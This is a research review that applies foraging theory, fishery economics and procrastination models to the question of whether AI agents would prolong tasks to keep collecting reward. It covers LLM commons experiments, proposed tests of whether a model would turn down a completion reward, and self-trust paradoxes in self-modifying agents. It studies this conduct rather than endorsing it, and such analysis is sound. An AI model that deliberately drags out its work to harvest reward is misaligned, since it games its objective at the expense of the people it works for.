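Rats often stay too long at a source that is running out. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the best stay was 89 seconds when travel between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and the rats stayed longer than this on average in every condition. Their first visits were close to the best length or shorter, but their visits grew longer during each session, reaching almost twice the best length in some conditions. If the rats had been gradually learning the best length, their later visits should have been closer to it.

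Overstaying is not universal. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023) found that rats stayed too long when travel delays were short but left too early when they were long. The rats correctly stayed longer when the delay was longer, but they didn't adjust enough.

People generally come close to the theorem in simple laboratory tasks. Wolfe, in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, uses the example of berry picking and notes that people stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away. *Research on re-searching* (2024) also found that people left close to the recommended point, with some overstaying. But individuals can differ widely. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024), some people stayed far too long while the gerbils did not, even though the experimenters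 had warned the people that searching for every last reward would hurt their results.

Time pressure may make people leave too soon. Kasarda, Bahuguna and colleagues (2026), in *BitterBuster*, had 60 people search for "bitter" creatures in the houses of four virtual neighbourhoods. In a 20-minute first round, players typically left a neighbourhood when their rate of finding creatures there had fallen to about their overall average, which is the optimal point under the theorem. In the two 10-minute rounds that followed, they tended to leave while their rate was still above that average. Every player did the shorter rounds last, so practice could also have contributed. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, also report that people adjust to time limits.

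A forager that stays too long at a source may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about it. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* (2025) found that animals overstayed most where rewards declined quickly, as though they had underestimated the rate of decline.

Staying longer can also be a way to learn. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a forager that doesn't know how rich its patches are. As it eats, the gaps between finds grow longer, and from their lengths it can infer how much food the patch held at the start. In one simulation, every patch held ten items. A forager trying to get the most food typically left after 3.5 units of time when travel was easy and 8.2 when it was hard. A forager trying to learn how much the patches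 held stayed for about 31 units in both cases, long enough to eat nearly everything.

The effect reverses when the forager knows how much rich and poor patches hold but not how common each type is. It then learns more by visiting many patches, so a forager seeking information leaves rich patches earlier than one seeking food.

Even a forager that wants only food has to judge when a patch is running out, and a long gap between finds might just be bad luck. Kilpatrick and El Hady find that the best cue depends on how much the patches vary. When patches are similar, the forager should leave after eating a set number of items. When their richness varies by more than about a quarter, it does better to leave when too long has passed since its last find, because a long gap then suggests that the patch was poor from the start.

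## Sources that grow back

Some sources replace what an agent takes from them, unlike the worker's chest of coins. Suppose her job comes with a fishpond instead, and she earns one coin for every tonne of fish she catches. The fish she leaves will breed, so she has to decide how many to leave.

The mathematician Colin Clark worked out the standard answer in the 1970s. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, present it for a fishery with a single owner. The stock of fish is x, it grows by F(x) per period, and the owner harvests h per period, so the stock changes at the rate

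dx/dt = F(x) − h.

Growth is zero in an empty pond and in a full one, and positive in between. Each extra tonne of fish adds less growth than the one before. If the owner catches exactly the growth, F(x), the stock stays the same and she can repeat the catch forever.

### How much to leave

Suppose she is doing this and considers leaving one more tonne in the pond for good. That costs her one coin today. The larger stock then grows by an extra F′(x) per period, where F′(x) is the slope of the growth curve, and she can catch the extra growth in every later period. At a discount rate of δ, a payment of F′(x) per period forever is worth F′(x)/δ. Leaving the tonne therefore pays if F′(x) is greater than δ. She should let the stock rise while the slope is above δ, fish it down while the slope is below δ, and hold it at the level x* where

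F′(x*) = δ.

The same rule of comparing growth with the discount rate applies to the last tonne of fish in the pond. The growth here comes from breeding rather than from a rising price, as it does in Hotelling's rule.

A fish stock grows fastest per tonne when it is small. If δ is higher than even that growth rate, no stock size satisfies the equation. Every tonne is then worth more caught than left in the water, so the owner does best by wiping out the stock, even if she has no rivals and knows everything about the fishery.

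A common growth curve is the logistic one. With a growth rate of 0.5 and a capacity of 100 tonnes, it is

F(x) = 0.5x(1 − x/100),

and its slope is 0.5 − 0.01x. At a discount rate of 0.1, which corresponds to γ of about 0.905, the slope equals the discount rate at a stock of 40 tonnes. That stock yields 12 tonnes a period, and 12 coins a period forever is worth 12/0.1, or 120 coins.

She could catch slightly more each period by keeping a larger stock, because the pond's growth peaks at 12.5 tonnes a period when it holds 50 tonnes. But to raise the stock from 40 tonnes to 50, she would have to give up 10 tonnes of catch now, and the extra half tonne a period is worth only 5 coins.

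If the pond starts with more or less than 40 tonnes of fish, she should bring it to 40 as fast as she can. If the pond is full, she catches 60 tonnes at once. If it holds only 10, she catches nothing for about 3.6 periods while the fish recover. That plan is worth about 84 coins today, compared with 10 for catching the fish immediately. Clark and colleagues note that for an overfished stock the rule requires the drastic step of closing the fishery completely. Anyone watching the worker during the closure would see her neither fishing nor finishing the job, although she is following the plan that earns her the most.

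### Adding the "done" button

Now suppose the worker can also press "done", which gives her a completion reward R and ends her access to the pond. The pond holds 40 tonnes and δ is 0.1.

If her net can land no more than 12 tonnes a period, she can't empty the pond before she finishes, so she gives up the remaining fish by finishing. The pond is then equivalent to a wage of 12 coins a period. She keeps the pond if R is below 120 and finishes at once if R is above 120.

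If she can catch all the fish before finishing, finishing is worth 40 + R. She now keeps the pond only if R is below 80. A designer can therefore get the task finished with a smaller completion reward by letting the agent collect everything in the source first.

At a discount rate of 0.6 (γ of about 0.55), it is no longer worth keeping any stock for its growth, because the slope of the growth curve is never more than 0.5. Twelve coins a period forever is worth only 20 coins, while the 40 tonnes are worth 40 coins today. If she can catch them all, she empties the pond and then finishes for any positive completion reward R. If the net limits her to 12 tonnes a period, she stays as long as R is below 20.

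| Discount rate | Value of 12 coins a period | Keeps the pond if finishing forfeits the fish | Keeps the pond if she can catch the fish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | R below 120 | R below 80 |
| 0.6 | 20 | R below 20 | Never |

The impatient worker finishes the job promptly when she can, but she destroys the pond in the process. This matters if someone wants the pond as well as the finished job.

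### When the simple rule fails

The rule F′(x*) = δ assumes that catching a tonne costs nothing, however few fish remain, and that every tonne earns the same reward. Several economists have shown that the conclusion about emptying the pond depends heavily on these assumptions.

Fish usually become harder to catch as they become scarcer. Clark and colleagues let the cost of catching a tonne, c(x), rise as the stock falls. With a price of p per tonne, the rule becomes

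F′(x*) − c′(x*)F(x*)/(p − c(x*)) = δ.

c(x) falls as the stock grows, so c′ is negative and the second term adds to the return from leaving fish in the water. An extra tonne in the pond breeds and also makes every later catch cheaper. Suppose catching a tonne costs 10/x coins. At a discount rate of 0.1, the best stock rises from 40 to about 47 tonnes. At 0.6, the worker now keeps about 22 tonnes instead of emptying the pond.

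With this cost she would never fish below 10 tonnes anyway, because the last fish would cost more to catch than they earn. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, makes the general argument in reply to an earlier model by the economist Vernon Smith. If the catch per worker falls towards zero as the fish disappear, the cost of a tonne rises without limit, so even a very impatient owner should preserve some stock forever. Sinn adds that this may not hold for fish that swim in dense groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which can stay easy to catch until the last haul.

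The value of the catch can also level off as the catch grows. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, consider benefits that are not proportional to the harvest. They find that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. If the initial stock is large enough, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate.

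A worker who cares only about today can still keep a source alive if she has no use for more than a certain amount. Suppose she can sell only 10 tonnes of fish a period, so she catches only 10. A pond with 60 tonnes grows by 12 a period and survives, but a pond with 20 tonnes grows by only 8, so the same catch eventually empties it.

Other complications favor destroying the source. Some populations die out once they fall below a minimum size. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves that an owner whose stock is just above this minimum should harvest it to extinction at any positive discount rate, as long as catching some fish is still profitable once the stock is below the minimum. As the stock gets closer to the minimum, it grows more slowly, and the wait for a worthwhile harvest becomes arbitrarily long. The value of waiting therefore shrinks towards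 zero, while harvesting now still brings a profit.

In *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, Olson and Roy (1996) study owners whose reward depends on the size of the stock as well as on the catch. They show that conservation can be optimal even if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate at every stock size. In their numerical example, an extra unit of stock never adds more than 0.37 units of growth. At a discount rate of 0.1, the owner conserves the resource from any starting stock. At 0.45, she harvests small stocks to extinction but conserves larger ones. At 0.47, she conserves only stocks of intermediate size. If she started with a large stock, her best plan would leave so little for the next period that she would then want to harvest the rest, so she takes everything immediately.

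How an agent treats a source is therefore weak evidence of how patient it is. Two agents with the same discount rate can treat their sources in opposite ways if one starts with a source that is nearly exhausted.

### Cutting and replanting

A forest also grows back, but the owner harvests it all at once and then replants. In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann worked out how to value land where this cycle repeats, and his method also gives the best age for felling the trees.

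Let V(T) be the value of the timber at age T. An owner who will fell the trees only once should wait until their growth rate, V′(T)/V(T), has dropped to δ. If she can replant for free and repeat the cycle forever, the total value of all the harvests is V(T)/(e^(δT) − 1). This is greatest when

V′(T)/V(T) = δ/(1 − e^(−δT)).

The right-hand side is greater than δ, so she should fell the trees while they are still growing faster than the discount rate. Old trees take up land where young ones could grow, and waiting delays this harvest and every later one.

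Suppose the timber is worth T² coins after T years and the discount rate is 5 percent. An owner who cuts the trees once should wait 40 years, while one who keeps replanting should cut them every 32 years, because cutting sooner brings all the later harvests forward. The queue of jobs shortened the worker's stay for the same reason. If cutting the trees ends an agent's episode, there are no later harvests, so its best policy is to wait 40 years.

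### Two at one pond

So far, only the owner has taken from the source. In "The Great Fish War" (1980), the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analyzed two countries that fish the same waters. Each country cares only about its own catch and can't control how much the other takes.

In their model, the stock y left after fishing becomes y^α by the next season, with α between 0 and 1. The waters can hold a stock of at most 1. A country's reward each season is the logarithm of its catch, so each extra fish adds less reward than the one before. The following example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

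Take a single country first, and suppose it always catches a fixed proportion of the stock. Let B be the value to it of a stock that is larger by one unit on the logarithmic scale. The larger stock raises this season's reward by 1 and raises next season's stock by α on the same scale, so B = 1 + αγB, which gives B = 1/(1 − αγ). The country chooses its catch c from a stock x to maximise

log c + αγB log(x − c).

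Setting the derivative to zero gives c/(x − c) = (1 − αγ)/(αγ). With αγ = 0.45, the country catches 55 fish for every 45 it leaves.

With two countries, each faces the same problem except that the remaining stock is x − c₁ − c₂. B doesn't change, because a 1 percent larger stock still raises each country's catch by 1 percent, however small the catch. Each country therefore catches 55 fish for every 45 that remain after both have fished. The stock divides in the ratio 55 : 55 : 45, so the share left in the water drops from 45 percent to 45/155, or 29 percent. With five countries it would be 14 percent.

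In the long run, a single country keeps the stock at 45 percent of capacity, while two countries sharing the same waters keep it at 29 percent. Their combined catch also settles lower, at about 0.21 a season compared with about 0.25 for a single country.

The fish survive in this model because the logarithm makes a catch of zero infinitely bad. The worker's reward is instead proportional to her catch. If a rival with a big enough net is going to empty the pond before her next turn, she should take what she can now, because any fish she leaves are lost to her. She would then have no source left to protect, so any positive completion reward would be enough to make her finish.

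### Programs that learn to harvest

A fairly simple learning program can manage a renewable source well when no other agents compete for it. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, derived equations for the average behavior of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. They applied the equations to an agent harvesting a stock with logistic growth. The agent could take nothing, 20 percent less than the stock's maximum regrowth, or 20 percent more than it. Taking more always gave a higher immediate reward, unless the stock was exhausted.

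At γ = 0.9, the agent's average reward was within 1.5 percent of the optimal discounted policy's in all four versions of the task. In the smallest version, a completely patient policy would have earned 25 percent more. The agent missed this reward because of its discount factor, much as the foraging agents of Wispinski and colleagues overstayed because of theirs.

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that failed at Flower, a game in which each flower starts out worth nothing and grows until it is worth ten points. When the agent picks a flower and moves away, another begins to grow in its place. The best strategy is to wait until the flowers are fully grown. The agents' scores rose as they learned where the flowers were, then fell because they collected the flowers too quickly for new ones to grow. They averaged 229 points, while a planning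 program that could simulate the game averaged 605. An agent can therefore earn less from a source that grows back as it gets faster at collecting from it.

### Language models at a shared lake

Most of the evidence about language models and renewable sources comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to study cooperation and described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its main scenario, five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers. A run lasts up to 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

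Each ton left in the lake becomes two tons the next month until the lake is full, so a single planner with any discount factor above 0.5 should leave 50 tons and catch the other 50. Each of the five agents would then get 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year.

The 2024 models mostly did much worse. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs across the three scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent. Many smaller models emptied the lake in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 tons.

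When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 percent. They also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink. The groups then survived four months longer on average. But besides prompting the agents to think about everyone's behavior, the sentence gave them the exact sustainable amount, so they didn't have to calculate it.

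Rivalry can produce the same collapse in agents without language. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt the GovSim fishery for Q-learning agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A planner's solution kept fish in the lake for all 12 months and gave each agent 120 tons. Five agents that learned independently, each from its own catch, requested about 48 tons apiece from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. Half of each agent's choices during training were random, so if one agent held back, the others would usually have emptied the lake anyway.

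Bharadwaj and colleagues' own algorithm, Kant-Q, lets an agent learn only from steps on which all the agents happened to choose the same action. Each agent therefore learns what would happen if everyone acted as it does. When the agents also synchronized their exploration, they matched the planner's result in groups of both 5 and 200. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't protect against an agent that doesn't follow it.

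A prompt can have a similar effect on language models. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents first described their roles and said whether they were competing for the same resource. Each then asked for 10 tons in the first month, though no one had proposed that figure.

### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and the pool doubles after each round, with the same cap. In one version, all four are equal. In another, a "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. The table gives the percentage of the five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

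| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The results for equal agents look far better than those from GovSim, but the rewards were different. Every round, each of Borah's agents earned a quarter of whatever remained in the pool, plus a third of what it took. The agents were therefore rewarded for leaving the pool alone, whereas GovSim's agents earned nothing for what they left in the lake.

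A king is close to a sole owner, since nobody can take anything after him until the next round. Emptying the pool is usually bad for him too. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what the others left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. The four agents together earned about $42, compared with about $950 in GPT-4o's runs. Yet GPT-4o-mini had chosen a sustainable amount every time Borah tested it on separate questions about the same game.

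Some kings did much better. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. The prompt stated how many rounds remained, and an agent that knows which round is last should preserve the source until then and use it up.

### Shortage

Two further studies made the source too small for everyone's needs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users with a shared energy reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The prompt told each agent to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

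The three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, preserved the reserve when its fastest refill rate covered their combined needs of 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the fastest rate was only 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, they drew the reserve down. It then averaged 39 to 58 percent below the half-full level, depending on the model, and the agents' own service later got worse.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with calculated policies for users who each care only about their own service. At γ = 0.95, such users cut back enough to keep the reserve at least half full, but at γ = 0.90 they let it fall an average of 58 percent below that level. The models therefore behaved like impatient optimisers, though the comparison doesn't show why. The same behaviour could come from misjudging the refill rate, expecting the run to end soon, or giving little weight to later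 rounds.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on the GovSim lake. Each of the five agents now needed 7 tons a round to survive. With a healthy lake, which can supply 50 tons a round, all five survived 12 rounds in 52.5 percent of runs. This rose to 75 percent when the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

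When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a round for a group that needed 35, almost every group failed, with or without laws. The agents often proposed removing a member, a workable solution, but voted it down. In runs where they could pass laws, proposals passed only 1.6 percent of the time when the preview named the person to be removed. Letting the models reason at length before proposing laws and making decisions raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent.

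### Does failing to conserve mean a model can't prolong?

An agent that keeps a renewable source alive on purpose must predict how the source will respond and accept less reward now for more later. I think there is only weak evidence that models which empty a lake in the first month lack these abilities and so couldn't deliberately prolong a task.

Much of the evidence comes from groups. A model that predicts the others will empty the lake gains nothing by holding back, so a collapse doesn't show that it would mismanage a source of its own. The best evidence in GovSim that models can't manage a source comes from a separate test, in which Piatti and colleagues asked each model how much to harvest with no group discussion. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. But those models were from 2024, and on Borah's later questions, all six models tested could calculate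 the pool's regrowth almost perfectly and chose the sustainable strategy over a quick profit at least 92 percent of the time.

The results for Borah's kings are harder to dismiss, because several models could answer the questions correctly and still destroyed a source that they largely controlled, to their own disadvantage. This suggests that some models don't apply what they can work out, at least when nobody asks them to work it out first. GPT-4o's kings show that not every model has this problem.

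A model that reliably depletes the lake might still be good at prolonging other tasks, because the lake experiments test a harder skill than most opportunities for prolongation require. When an agent is rewarded for each step, collecting a reward now doesn't shrink later ones. The agent can keep the source alive by continuing, without predicting regrowth or giving up anything except the completion reward.

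They also don't test whether an agent would turn down a completion reward to keep its source, because none of these groups had a task to complete. A model could conserve the lake perfectly for 12 months and still press a "done" button as soon as it was given one. An experimenter could test this by giving one model a pond of its own and varying the completion reward. In the example with a discount rate of 0.1, a model that maximised its return would keep the pond if the reward was below 80 coins, and empty it and finish if the reward was higher.

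## Kinds of procrastination

An agent may also leave a job unfinished when keeping it open earns no reward. *Procrastination* here means putting off completion for any reason. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. *Trajectories of procrastination among Swedish University students over one academic year* applies it only to delaying something one meant to do despite expecting to be worse off, and excludes strategic delay.

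*Weighting waiting* simulates several sources of delay with reinforcement learning models and argues that discounting distant rewards, the usual explanation for procrastination, covers only some of them. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, consider both good and bad decisions as causes of procrastination.

### When every day is better than the last

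Suppose a job pays 1 − 1/n coins if the worker finishes on day n, and nothing until then. She values later coins as much as earlier ones. Finishing on day 2 pays 0.5 coins, on day 10 0.9, and on day 100 0.99. Waiting from day n to the next day always adds 1/(n(n + 1)) coins, so there is no best day to finish. If she keeps waiting for a better day, she never finishes and gets nothing.

A common way of planning in reinforcement learning can make an agent procrastinate forever. The agent assigns each day a value, which must equal the larger of the reward for finishing that day and the value of the next day. A value of 1 for every day meets this requirement, because the reward for finishing is always less than 1. An agent that relies on these values waits every day and receives a reward of 0.

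This job has no source of reward to keep alive, because all the coins come at completion. The worker whose payments shrank by 20 percent a step did have one, and she also had no best time to finish at γ = 1.

A discount solves the problem here, because waiting past day n is then worthwhile only if 1/n² is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the tenth and eleventh days tie as the best time to finish. A fee of 0.01 coins for each day of delay also makes the tenth day best, and a deadline makes the worker finish on the last day allowed. Without any of these, she could settle for 99 percent of the limit and finish on day 100, but any cut-off like this is arbitrary because a slightly higher one would earn more.

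Discounting doesn't stop an agent from putting off a reward forever if the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it. If a prize doubles every day and γ = 0.9, each day's wait makes it worth 1.8 times as much, so the agent never collects it. Even a large risk of losing the prize may not make the agent collect it. If a coin toss triples the prize on heads and destroys it on tails, one more toss always raises the expected prize by half, but an agent that never stops tossing is certain to lose everything.

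### Leaving the button to a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, described a related puzzle, the *procrastination paradox*, in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a simple version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

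The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that it can safely leave the button alone for now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

Unlike the job with a reward of 1 − 1/n, this problem has an easy solution, which is to press the button now. The agent fails because each version of it relies on the next to press the button, so none of them does.

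Fallenstein and Soares formalise this with an agent that presses the button by default and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove that waiting is safe, the agent must assume that anything its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, that system must be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem in logic, such a system can prove anything, including falsehoods.

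An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard theory of sets, can't make this assumption, so it presses the button. But it also can't use the argument to justify replacing itself with a new version that is obviously safe. This difficulty is known as the *Löbian obstacle*. Researchers have looked for ways to let an agent trust its successors without bringing back the paradox:

- **Weaker successors.** Each version uses a slightly weaker proof system than the one before, and trusts only weaker systems. If the first version is seven levels above ZFC, the agent can put off the button seven times before a version that uses ZFC presses it. However, the agent can also justify only seven rewrites of itself in this way.
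- **Limited trust.** Each version trusts the next only about claims that a finite check could refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". The claim that someone will eventually press the button is not of this type, because no finite wait can refute it. The agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares extend this to discounted rewards, where the distant future can affect the total only by a small, known amount.
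- **Probabilities instead of proofs.** Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system of this kind ran into almost the same paradox. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They sketch proofs that such agents have no wish to modify themselves, but consider one of their assumptions, that an agent's separate decisions are well coordinated, too strong to be satisfying.

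Even if each version of an agent trusts the next, the button may never be pressed. An agent that is certain its successor will press the button has no reason to change the successor, but it also has no reason to press the button itself.

Discounting future reward gives the agent a reason to press the button now. At γ = 0.99, pressing it a step later is worth only 0.99 times as much, so the agent can't prove that waiting is as good. A known last step also helps, because the final version of the agent has no successor to rely on. Waiting doesn't keep a source of reward alive here, since an unpressed button gives no reward.

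### Preferences that change from day to day

Suppose a worker must eventually do a job that takes 10 units of effort today, and the effort rises by 20 percent a day. She counts today's effort in full but gives all future effort a weight of 0.7, however far off it is.

The job takes 10 coins of effort today and 12 tomorrow, but she counts tomorrow's 12 as 8.4, so she puts the job off. The next day she compares 12 coins now with 14.4 a day later, which she counts as 10.08, and puts it off again. She always counts the effort of doing the job a day later as 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84, times the effort of doing it immediately, so she always waits. After ten days, the job takes 62 coins.

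She never planned to wait that long. On the first day, she would rather do the job immediately than in two days, because she counts the effort of doing it then as 10.08 coins. She waits only because she expects to do the job the next day.

In *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2023) credit economists George Akerlof (1991) and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) with formalising the idea that people procrastinate because they put extra weight on the present. This is called *present bias*. A *naive* person doesn't expect to have the same bias tomorrow, while a *sophisticated* person does.

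This difference matters a lot if the worker has a ten-day deadline. If she is naive, she does the job on the last day, when it takes 52 coins of effort. If she is sophisticated, she works backwards from the deadline. On day 9 she would leave the job until day 10. Putting it off on day 8 would therefore mean waiting two days, which she counts as slightly worse than doing it immediately, so she would do it on day 8. By the same reasoning, she would do the job on day 6, day 4 or day 2, but not on the odd-numbered days. So she waits on day 1 and does the job on day 2, when it takes 12 coins of effort.

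Adding an ordinary discount would make the delay worse, because it further reduces the weight of future effort. A commitment works better, because a worker who has to choose on day 1 between binding herself to day 2 or day 3 picks day 2. But a naive worker sees no need to bind herself, so someone else may have to set the date. A fee of more than 1.6 coins for not doing the job on day 1 would also work. If she paid it the next day, it would have to be about 2.3 coins, because she also gives future payments a weight of 0.7.

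Procrastination caused by present bias needs no reward source, only a cost that a person would rather bear later. If finishing brought an immediate reward, present bias would make them more eager to finish. Standard reinforcement learning uses a constant discount factor, so an agent's preference between two outcomes on fixed dates never reverses as the dates get closer. An optimal agent with such an objective therefore can't procrastinate in this way.

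### Putting off a loss

An agent with a constant discount factor can still delay endlessly if finishing brings a loss, as it does for the debtor Tannira and Bettencourt describe. Suppose she owes 100 coins, the debt grows by 3 percent a year and her discount rate is 5 percent, both compounded continuously. After 50 years she will owe 448 coins, but she values that debt at only 37 coins today.

Unlike the worker with present bias, she would choose the same plan again every year and refuse any commitment to pay early. She pays at once only if her discount rate falls below 3 percent or the interest on the debt rises above 5 percent.

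If the loss's growth rate keeps rising, there can be a best time to accept it. Suppose the debt is 100 coins, its growth rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, and the debtor's discount rate is 5% a year. She should pay after five years, when the growth rate reaches her discount rate. Paying then is equivalent to losing 88 coins today, while waiting ten years is no better than paying 100 immediately.

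She may also pay because waiting is unpleasant. Suppose the debt stays at 100 coins, but worrying about it is as bad for her as losing 2.5 coins a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, worrying forever is equivalent to losing 50 coins today, so she still never pays. If the worry is as bad as losing 7.5 coins a year, worrying forever is equivalent to losing 150 coins today, and she pays immediately. Tannira and Bettencourt use this kind of dread to explain why many people prefer to get a loss over with.

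The debtor has no source of reward, because her unpaid debt earns her nothing. The same situation arises in reinforcement learning when the reward for completing the task is negative.

### Waiting for information

Sometimes an agent waits because it will make a better choice later. Suppose a repairer has to fit one of two parts. The first is worth 50 coins to her. The second is equally likely to be worth 90 coins or nothing, and a test tomorrow will show which.

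If she chooses today, she should fit the first part and get 50 coins. If she waits for the test, she can fit the second part if it is good and the first if it isn't, and get 70 coins on average. At γ = 0.9, those 70 coins are worth 63 today, so she should wait. Once she has the result, she has nothing more to learn, so she finishes the repair.

When information arrives gradually, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, find that waiting is often optimal if the options are hard to tell apart and delay is cheap. In their model, an agent chooses between a known reward and an uncertain one that it can measure only with some error. They also show how quickly further measurements lose their value. After j measurements, one more can improve the expected reward by at most

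σ/√(2πj(j + 1)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If σ is 10 coins, this limit is 2.8 coins after one measurement and 0.9 after four. If each further measurement costs 1 coin in delay, and claiming the chosen reward costs nothing, the agent should never wait for a fifth.

A heavy discount or an early deadline would stop the repairer from waiting, but the customer would get a worse repair on average. Giving the repairer the test result sooner or letting her swap the parts later would be better. She has no reward source, but an agent that has one can learn from it while drawing on it. The forager, for example, ate nearly all the food in a patch to find out how much it held.

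### Leaving it to somebody else

A worker may also wait, hoping that someone else will do the job. *It’s Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies this in *labour games*, where a group of agents has to complete U units of work within T steps. At each step, every agent either does one unit, which reduces its own reward, or does nothing. If the group misses the deadline, every agent receives a penalty.

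Suppose the job has 10 units and a limit of 30 steps, and each unit takes the worker one step and costs her 1 coin. The penalty for failure is 20 coins, so she would do all the work herself if she had to. If she knew no one would help, it wouldn't matter when she did it. But if others might help, working early could mean doing units they would have done, so she does nothing for 20 steps and starts when 10 remain. Whenever someone else does a unit, she can wait a step longer.

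If there are two such workers, both start working when 10 steps remain. After they have done one unit each, each sees that the other is willing to work, so they stop until 4 steps remain and then finish the last 8 units together. If the penalty were only 6 coins, neither would start, because although they could avoid the penalty by doing 5 units each, neither would risk having to do all 10.

Schiavone and colleagues also trained four agents on a game of this type. Only two had penalties large enough to justify doing the whole job alone. The group quickly learned to finish on the last possible step. The two with large penalties each did about half the work, and the others did very little. When the researchers cut the cost of each agent's first unit by 90 percent, the other two contributed more. According to their analysis, this change can allow agents to complete jobs that would otherwise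 fail, but they still finish at the last moment.

Schiavone and colleagues conclude that such agents would never finish without a deadline. A fee for delay can help if it exceeds the expected saving from waiting. For example, if a job costs 1 coin and there is a 5 percent chance each step that someone else will do it, waiting a step saves 0.05 coins on average, so a fee above 0.05 coins per step makes it better to start now. Assigning the job to one worker removes the reason to wait for help, though she would still need a reason to start early.

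The basic game has no source of reward. Rewarding agents for each unit of work would create one. Schiavone and colleagues note that robots rewarded for cleaning may work inefficiently and often fail to finish.

### Why delay alone doesn't reveal its cause

Different causes can produce exactly the same delay. Take the job whose effort starts at 10 coins on Monday and rises by 20 percent a day, and give it to four workers. All four put it off every day, but they respond differently when someone changes the terms:

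| Why she waits | If she must choose on Monday between Wednesday and Thursday | What would make her do it on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| She gives all future costs a weight of 0.7 and is naive about it | Wednesday | A fee above 1.6 coins for each day of delay |
| She discounts at γ = 0.7 | Thursday | A fee above 3 coins for each day of delay |
| She doesn't discount, but expects a 25 percent chance each day that a colleague will do it | Thursday | Learning that the colleague won't do it |
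| She doesn't discount, but her daily pay while the job is open exceeds the daily rise in effort | Thursday | Ending the pay |

Only the last worker has a reward source, and only she is prolonging the job. An observer who recorded only when each worker finished could not tell her from the others.

Even the choice between Wednesday and Thursday can be misleading. Suppose a fifth worker thinks the customer may cancel the job, which would save her the effort. She thinks the chance of this is equally likely to be 50 percent a day or 1 percent a day. On Monday she also prefers Wednesday to Thursday, like the worker with present bias, but when Wednesday comes, she does the job. After two days without a cancellation, she thinks the 50 percent figure is less likely, so waiting is less attractive. Tannira and Bettencourt show more generally that uncertainty about a hazard makes a person discount long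 delays at a lower rate than short ones, a pattern that people often attribute to impatience.

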